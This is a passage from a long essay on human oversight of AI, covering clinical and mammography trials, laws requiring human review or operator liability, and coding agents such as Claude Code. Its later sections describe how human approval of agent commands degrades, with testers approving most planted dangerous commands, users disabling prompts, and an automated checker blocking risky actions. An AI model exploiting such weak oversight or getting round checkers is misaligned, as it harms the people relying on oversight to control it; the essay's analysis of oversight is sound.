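In the first trial, the two-point difference between the groups of physicians could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% alone, but the physicians who used it gained almost nothing. This may be partly because the researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians had no training in using it. In the other two trials, the AI clearly helped, but neither trial showed that a person working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

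Everett and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI answers first. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they had to give their own first, which was not a significant difference. This is weak evidence against the view of the designers of critiquing systems, who wanted the person to answer first. But those designers' best evidence came from a case in which the computer's suggestion was poor, and the order could still matter when the AI is wrong, even if it makes no difference when the AI is usually right.

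In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, and OpenAI reported on a program much like a critiquing system, which they had studied across nearly 40,000 patient visits. The program ran in the background, checked what clinicians entered, and interrupted them only if it found a serious problem. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program than among those who didn't. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

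### When the public asks a chatbot

People without medical training have even more trouble getting knowledge out of a model. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what it might be and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

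The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, while the group without a model did better, at about 47%. People with a model were no better at deciding where to seek help than those without.

Some of the loss occurred because people often left out important symptoms, much as Suchman's photocopier users did things that the machine could not detect. The model still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations or more, so much of the remaining loss occurred when people had to pick the right suggestion from several. The researchers also had another language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, so a company that tests its chatbot only in this way is likely to overestimate how well it works.

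The models in the trial, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. A newer model that asks better questions could recover much of the lost information, so the low scores don't measure how well current chatbots would do. But a better exam score would not show that a new model had solved the problem, since the old ones already scored about 95%. Developers would have to test it with members of the public.

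### Sharing out the mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray that can show breast cancer. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this arrangement or one with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover the cancers found within two years of screening.

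| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because they are often aggressive and include those that the radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse than two radiologists, but not that it prevented such cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women who had them. The clearest gain was a lighter workload, as the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

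In Goh's trials, the physician and the AI worked on the same question, and the physician had to reconcile their answers. In Sweden, the program's main job was to decide how much human attention each mammogram should get. For most women it replaced the second radiologist, and the first could decide without having to accept or reject a diagnosis from the program. When a machine is usually right, a person who can overrule it has many right answers to change to wrong ones, which makes it hard to improve on the machine's results. This matters much less when the machine is deciding where people should look.

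The division of work was incomplete, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and could see the program's score and its marks on suspicious areas. The trial also can't show synergy, because it compared a mixed team with a human one and had no group in which the AI worked alone. To find out whether the remaining radiologist is needed for the lowest scores, researchers would have to let the program clear women with those scores by itself, as Oxipit's ChestLink does with healthy chest X-rays.

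A large German study used the AI in another limited role. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the program rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. This happened in about 4,000 of some 260,000 examinations. Radiologists accepted roughly 1,100 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the study's overall detection rates are less reliable than those from the Swedish study, but the alerts clearly helped find cancers that a radiologist had at first missed.

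### What a test score leaves out

Defenders of cooperation can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing, because the test cases include few rare events, come with the context already supplied, and leave out the question of who is accountable for mistakes.

The point about rare events is correct. A test of a few hundred cases will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000, so a person who slightly lowers the average score could still be worth having. Suppose that in every 10,000 cases she adds ten ordinary errors and has a 50% chance of preventing the one disaster. She is worth having if a disaster is more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary error, as it may well be in medicine or air defence.

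Ahuja uses the false missile warning of 1960 to make this argument, and worries that people will have less chance to catch such mistakes as they become less familiar with how their systems work. But the argument depends on the 50% figure. The officers in 1960 knew something the computer didn't and had a few minutes to think. Someone who has approved 9,999 correct answers in a row may have neither advantage, and may have stopped checking. She may also err in the same cases as the machine, a danger that Yasseri and colleagues say could result from making people and machines depend on each other. A hospital should estimate her chance of catching a disaster, by secretly adding a few known failures to her work, before assuming that she provides protection.

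Context is a better argument. Medical histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses in Agarwal's experiment, though a hospital could also give the histories to the program. More importantly, "AI alone" is a misleading name for what the trials measured. In Goh's trials, as in the blinded test of MYCIN, clinicians had already examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and written them down. The Oxford experiment shows how much can go wrong when users have to choose what to tell the program, even with a written case in front of them. Before removing the doctor, a clinic would need to know how well the program does with patients who describe their own symptoms, which a score of 92% on written cases doesn't measure.

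Accountability gives a hospital a reason to put someone in charge of a program, with the power to stop using it, but it doesn't require that person to check every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a useful measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. The hospital should still measure how many of the program's right answers its doctors change to wrong ones, because those errors can harm patients whatever the reason for keeping a doctor involved.

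## 2016 to today: Laws that require a human and laws that make the operator answer

Hospitals and employers sometimes keep a person involved in a decision because the law requires it. In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that computers make alone. Other laws let a machine decide but specify in advance who must answer for the result. Many of these laws did not yet fully apply in October 2026.

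| Law | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts decisions made solely by computer | Since May 2018 |
| US 21st Century Cures Act | Exempts some medical software from regulation if clinicians can check its reasons | Since December 2016 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires developers to make high-risk systems open to human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
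| California SB 947 | Bans dismissal by software alone | From 1 July 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Makes a company responsible for a self-driving car | In part now, the rest probably from late 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes developers liable for defective software | To products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously | Since 1 January 2026 |

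### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

France passed a law on computers, files and freedoms in January 1978, after an outcry over a government plan to link its records on citizens. Courts could no longer rely on an automated profile of someone's personality to judge their behaviour. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. People also gained a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

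Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. So a bank may be able to refuse a loan by computer, provided that someone will review the refusal if the applicant asks.

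A company could try to get round the word "solely" by paying someone to click "approve" on everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines, finalised in 2018, that require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A decision can also be split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA would explain the score only in general terms, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the applicant could not have got a proper explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would not have owed one and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

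Under the ruling, what people do with a score matters, not only who signs the letter. But the court set no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on the score. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal nearly every time. A lender that overrode the score in one case in five would be harder to classify, and overriding it might make its decisions worse. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

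### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU AI Act of 2024 also regulates the design of the system that a person oversees. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the rule, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to hire or dismiss people. A developer must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

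- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes. Its duty about automation bias looks especially weak, because explaining the bias to students only partly helped in Skitka's flight experiment.

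*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that because the Act focuses on developers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital can make overseers less careful by halving the time they have for each case, and the company that sold the program can't prevent this. Another article of the Act requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no minimum time per case.

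Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently noticed half of the false matches, together they would stop 75%. The real figure would be lower, because they will probably look at the same two photographs and often make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police and border control, where a false match may do the most harm.

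These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that an amending EU regulation, published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It will therefore be some time before anyone can test whether Article 14 improves oversight.

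### Advice that a clinician can check

The 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in 2016, treats a human's involvement as a reason to regulate less. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as medical devices, but the Act exempts software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images, such as ChestLink and AZtrauma, cannot qualify. MYCIN might have qualified, since a doctor could type WHY and read the rule it was applying.

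In its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally denied the exemption to programs that gave a single recommendation (roughly level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) instead of a list of options (roughly level 3). In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position and said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

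The exemption depends on whether the clinician can review the reasons, not on whether she does or whether reading them helps her notice bad advice. A language model can also write a convincing rationale that has little to do with how it produced its answer.

### California's ban on dismissal by software alone

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated management in October 2025 because he thought its rules were too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower one, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which covers only discipline and dismissal. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring and promotion.

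GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice that software was the main basis for the decision, with contact details for a person who can tell them more. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

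National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". Another weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. If a faulty time clock lost half of a worker's shifts, the software and the reviewer will both conclude that she was absent. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also counted the same evidence twice.

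Enforcement is weaker than in earlier drafts. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), legislators removed workers' right to sue under the law, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though courts can award more. But once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which matters because the employer has the records. The employer must then prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

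California also passed AB 1979, which bars clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. A program that reports healthy X-rays without a radiologist would probably conflict with such a rule, however accurate it was.

### A company on the register

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes nearly the opposite approach. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. A car that depends on a supervisor, as Uber's did in Tempe, would fail this test. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The trade association techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, calls this a much higher standard than that of the average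 driver.

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. The entity must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and its name goes on a public register. This deals with part of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, because people can find out before an accident which company is responsible.

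Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the car drives while it is driving itself. The user-in-charge is still responsible for things like their own fitness to drive, unpaid tolls and where they leave the car parked.

The car may signal that she must take over, with, say, ten seconds' notice before roadworks (an invented figure). If it runs a red light five seconds into that period, she commits no offence. If she hasn't responded after ten seconds, her protection normally ends, but the car must still deal safely with the situation. If it fails to do so and hits a barrier, she remains protected. She is also protected if she takes over just before a crash the car has caused, as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would. This is much fairer than the autopilot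 standards Elish criticised.

The government can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a single traffic offence. Company executives can also go to prison for up to five years for giving the government false safety information or withholding it. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone. Neither offence covers how the car drives, so a company that disclosed everything it should have would commit neither, even if its car killed someone.

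The government can require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for this information and can be guilty of an offence alongside the company. She must consent, and has a defence if she took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who knowingly went along with the offence are guilty too, which matters because the company might nominate somebody junior.

An earlier Act, from 2018, covers compensation. Part 1, headed *Automated vehicles*, makes the insurer liable if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or a programmer was at fault. The insurer can pay her and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This has a better chance of compensating her quickly than litigation, which lasted six years after the Key Largo crash.

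The scheme remains largely untried. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, and Parliament has not yet approved the safety principles. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, when that part of the Act came into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

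From 7 January 2027, companies may not advertise a car as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless the government has authorised it. Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) lists eight restricted terms. "Autopilot" is not among them, but a separate section of the Act covers communications likely to confuse people about what a car can do.

### Defective software and the autonomy defence

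The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to far more than cars. It counts software, including AI, as a product, which settles for Europe the old question of whether a program is a product or a service. Someone injured by defective software has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume the defect if the company refuses.

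The directive also addresses part of Matthias's argument about machines that learn. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that the lifts changed their own settings. But Matthias's executive, who only missed a meeting, would get no compensation under it, because the directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial loss.

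California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar defence for its chatbot. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that someone else was partly at fault or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law therefore does not close the responsibility gap for unforeseeable harms.

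Illinois added a third approach in 2026 by requiring large AI developers to undergo audits. Audits can find a fault before it hurts anyone, which matters most when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for afterwards. But their value depends on the auditor's access and independence, and an audit of the developer may miss a customer's mistake, such as an employer connecting a good program to a broken time clock.

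### One dismissal under both approaches

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent when she was on protected leave. Under SB 947, a manager has to check the flag before dismissing her. If he opens her file and sees the leave, he cannot use the flag and she keeps her job. If he only looks at the timecards again, he may "corroborate" the mistake. She will then get an accurate notice that a human reviewed the decision, but it will do little to help her.

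Under a pure liability approach, no human has to check a computer's decision. An employer may let a computer dismiss a worker, but must pay if the dismissal was unlawful. The worker loses her income in the meantime, and to be compensated she has to realise that she has a claim, find a lawyer and win.

Whether liability alone would make the employer check depends on how many wrongly dismissed employees win claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 1,000 employees a year, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewing each case for half an hour costs $20 in wages, or $20,000 in total, and catches 25 of the 50 mistakes. Each successful claim costs the employer $30,000. If one in ten wrongly dismissed employees wins a claim, the reviews save $75,000 in claims, so the employer would pay for them even if no law required it. If only one in 50 wins, the reviews save $15,000, and the employer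 is better off not checking. The break-even point is about one in 37.

A rule that requires review makes the employer pay for a review but lets it choose a bad one. One minute per case would cost about $670 a year and might catch almost nothing. Required review and liability work better together, because liability gives the employer a reason to review cases well, and required review protects people who would never have sued. California will have some of both from July 2027, since AB 316 already applies and other laws protect employees on leave.

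### Green's objection

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because promising human oversight helps governments justify using flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

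A lot of evidence supports Green's claim about people's abilities, but it is too strong as a general rule, since radiologists in the German mammogram study made good use of the program's alerts. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it requires knowing what a government would have done without the promise of oversight. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt after removing most human checks, so governments don't always need that promise to proceed.

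Green wanted to replace human oversight with what he called institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public could then review the plan, which would need democratic approval before going ahead. This process would be slow, and an agency could write a misleading justification. But it would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone got hurt, and publishing the legal advice of 2014 might have prevented Robodebt.

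### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Green's objection is mostly about people assigned to catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers may want a person involved for other reasons. They distinguished nine roles for that person, which are easier to see in the dismissal case.

| Job | What the manager might do |
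|---|---|
| Correct the system | Notice that the employee was on leave |
| Keep things working when it fails | Switch it off after it flags a whole shift |
| Justify the decision | Give her the reasons |
| Protect dignity | Listen to her and treat her as a person |
| Be accountable | Answer for a wrongful dismissal |
| Stand in for human values | Show that a person took part |
| Add friction | Prevent 500 dismissals in one afternoon |
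| Be a "warm body" | Keep a job that software might have taken |
| Act as an interface | Help her understand and use the process |

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argued that lawmakers often require a human without specifying which of these jobs the person should do, and so fail to provide what the job requires. Someone who corrects errors needs time and independent information, while someone who is accountable needs authority over the whole system. The jobs can also conflict, since a manager who is there to slow things down is poorly suited to an emergency. Lawmakers also commonly assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both, a mistake the three called the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from the Fitts list of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

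### Dignity without accuracy

On this view, a human decision could be worth having even if it were no more accurate than a machine's. In a California State Senate press release, the union that sponsored SB 947 asked the governor to "protect the dignity of work". Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued more precisely in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. Unlike software, a manager who dismisses someone knows what it would mean to lose his own job.

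A person can also hear an objection that the system has no way to record, such as the employee saying that her supervisor told her to stay at home. Hearing the objection may change the decision, so this is partly an argument about accuracy. We can isolate the value of dignity by imagining a manager who listens carefully and always reaches the same decision as the software. Many people would still prefer that hearing to an automatic email, and I don't think they are simply confused about what they want.

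The objection to requiring a human decision is that it may harm other people. Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people would often be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If managers wrongly dismissed ten more people a year than the software would have, those ten could fairly complain that they had lost their jobs to protect everyone else's dignity. A human decision also does little for dignity if the manager spends only a minute on each case.

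An employer could avoid most of this conflict by offering a hearing after the software's decision but before the dismissal takes effect, with a manager who can only overturn the decision in the employee's favour. The manager could then keep some people who deserved to be dismissed, but could not add any wrongful dismissals. A hearing would make less sense for a chest X-ray, because a patient has no side of the story to give about a shadow on her lung and mostly wants an accurate reading, whether from a person or a machine.

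## 2021 to today: From assistants to agents that act on their own

Few programmers work under a rule like Article 14, so they and their employers have mostly decided for themselves who must check the code that an AI writes. Since 2021, they have generally let AI do more work between human checks.

### What the programmer approves

In June 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers keep their code, released a preview of Copilot. It predicted the rest of a line, or the next few lines, and displayed its suggestion in grey. The programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion or went on typing. She saw every suggested line before it entered her file, although she might not read it carefully.

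By 2024, programs such as Cursor could take an instruction in English and draft changes to several files at once. Suppose an online shop wrongly charges tax on gift vouchers. The programmer describes the fault, the program marks the lines it would delete and add, and she accepts or rejects them. She is now judging code she didn't write, and she may not notice if the same fault remains in a file the program didn't change.

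An agent uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Claude Code, an agent that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, can search a company's code, edit it, run the tests, and try again if they fail. A programmer then usually submits the result as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the company's code.

| Tool | What the AI does between checks | What a person approves |
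|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Writes a line or a few lines | Each suggestion |
| Drafting | Writes changes to several files | The marked changes |
| Agent with permission prompts | Takes one action, such as running a command | The plan, many of the actions and the finished change |
| Agent without prompts | Works until it finishes or gets stuck | The plan, if she asks for one, and the finished change |

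An agent that uses permission prompts is at about level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only if the person approves. Without the prompts, its individual actions are at level 7 or higher.

Long unattended runs were still rare at the start of 2026. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that the median stretch of work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. By August, some companies were leaving agents to work overnight.

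### Approving 97% of requests

Claude Code at first needed permission to change a file or run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Many users turned the approval prompts off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is supervisory control, and Bainbridge thought people do this badly. The interruptions suggest that experienced users were still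 watching, but don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic's own engineers fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The engineers were right to intervene less if the agent needed less help, but interventions would also have fallen if the engineers had become bored and paid less attention.

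In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. It also ran the same commands past the automatic checker. (The published totals give two of the four numbers below by subtraction.)

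| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the checker caught 89%. Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If both had needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the checker alone.

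This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, but it probably exaggerates how careless programmers are, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product. It does not say how many safe commands the checker blocked in the test, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

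Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. A plan comes once, is written in plain language, and concerns what the programmer wants, which she knows better than the program does. But when she is asked to approve her sixtieth command of the afternoon, she may not know exactly what it does, so someone who checks plans well can still be poor at checking commands.

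Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That is sensible, but people who have spent months in auto mode will have had little practice at this.

### More code than people can read

Early trials mostly tested whether AI made programmers faster. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, though they believed afterwards it had made them about 20% faster.

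The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the time saved, because many programmers would not submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. The first trial still shows that programmers can be badly wrong about whether AI has saved them time.

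*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company for 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

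AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after she started using AI, and compared this with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by about 50%. Two other methods gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although the researchers think those methods underestimate a gain that grows with use. The typical code change also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the gains were greatest, so other firms will probably see smaller gains.

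Review did not keep up. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

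For every 100 changes made in early 2025, about 310 were made in April 2026, and the number that no other person had reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. Reviewers also did more. The number of changes with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, but most of the reviewers' extra work was approving changes without comment.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and many of the old reviews may have caught very little. But He and colleagues point out that their measures miss faults that appear later and code that becomes hard to maintain. If only an agent has read part of a program, the company may discover such problems only when someone has to repair it in a hurry.

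Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that, among changes by the same developer in the same month, an AI label did not make a change less likely to get a human review. Reviewers therefore seem to run out of time when a few people use AI to submit a great deal of code, rather than skipping review because an AI wrote it.

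The extreme case is the group the audit paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of the fleet operators' changes. The rate for the same group was only about 50% before agents were in use, so agents cannot fully explain the low rate.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. That may be reasonable if they were fixing spelling mistakes, but their changes needed more scrutiny if they didn't understand the code they were changing.

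### Research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic also measures how much of its own AI research its models do. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, a level on the company's own scale at which people still supervise the work, so the figure does not mean that 26% of the research is fully automated.

Anthropic knows its own research better than any outsider does, but it produced this number itself and used its own models for the ratings. Claude's share could also rise without Claude replacing anyone. If people kept leading the same 100 projects and Claude led 35 more, its share would be 26%. The figure doesn't measure whether the work Claude led was as useful as the rest. Still, the rise from under 1% is so large that something important has probably changed in how the company works, even if the exact percentage is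 doubtful.

### Why keep a person involved?

Ben Shneiderman, who had defended user control against Pattie Maes in 1997, argued in 2020 that designers don't have to choose between automation and human control. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* puts the two on separate axes, so a design can have a lot of both. One of its examples is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture, sees the result immediately and can take another.

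A coding agent can fit this description. It writes all the code, while the programmer decides what she wants, rejects bad plans and can undo the result. But a bad photograph does little harm, while an agent can take hundreds of actions on the way to a reasonable goal, and someone who controls the goal may have very little control over those actions. Defenders of automation can add that every control takes time to use. Shneiderman answers that many useful controls don't require anyone to approve each step. For example, he has called for records like an aircraft's flight recorder and for independent oversight.

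The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers, businesses and governments all had too much incentive to build machines that imitate people and replace them. The United States, for instance, taxes wages more heavily than capital. As machines become better substitutes for workers, the workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever owns the machines. The trap is that they may then have no power to change the arrangement. If machines make workers more valuable instead, the workers can insist on a share of the gains.

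Brynjolfsson also argued that imitating people is unambitious. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every task people did then, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but no vaccines. This is a good argument against machines that only do existing jobs, but a much weaker one against a machine that could also invent vaccines. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If each programmer at a company produces twice as much but customers don't want twice as much software, the company needs fewer programmers.

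Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took the strictest position. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), they ranked systems by how much control people give up. The highest level is a system that can write and run its own code without preset limits. They argued that the risks to people grow with each level, because a mistake can spread from one action to the next with nobody to stop it. They wanted developers to keep to systems in which people retain some control.

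The auto mode experiment is an awkward case for Mitchell and her colleagues. Replacing the human approver with a program gave the agent more freedom from human control, yet the program would have blocked more of the dangerous commands. Risk therefore doesn't always rise as human control falls, at least when that control was poor. Mitchell and her colleagues can reply that auto mode is itself a limit that people designed, and that it sends the decision back to a person after repeated blocks. Their strongest point is that a system without limits can make an irreversible error, which is more severe than the many small errors a careless approver lets through.

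Xu adds that AI alone will be unable to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations "in the foreseeable future". This may be true today, but unlike Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power, the argument gets weaker each time the machines improve, as does Licklider's case for symbiosis.

### Cost, speed and abundance

Some companies openly aim for full automation. Mechanize, an American start-up, announced in April 2025 that it would build training environments to enable "the full automation of the economy". Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, said this could produce vast abundance and a much higher standard of living. To show the size of the opportunity, the company noted that wages worldwide total about $60 trillion a year.

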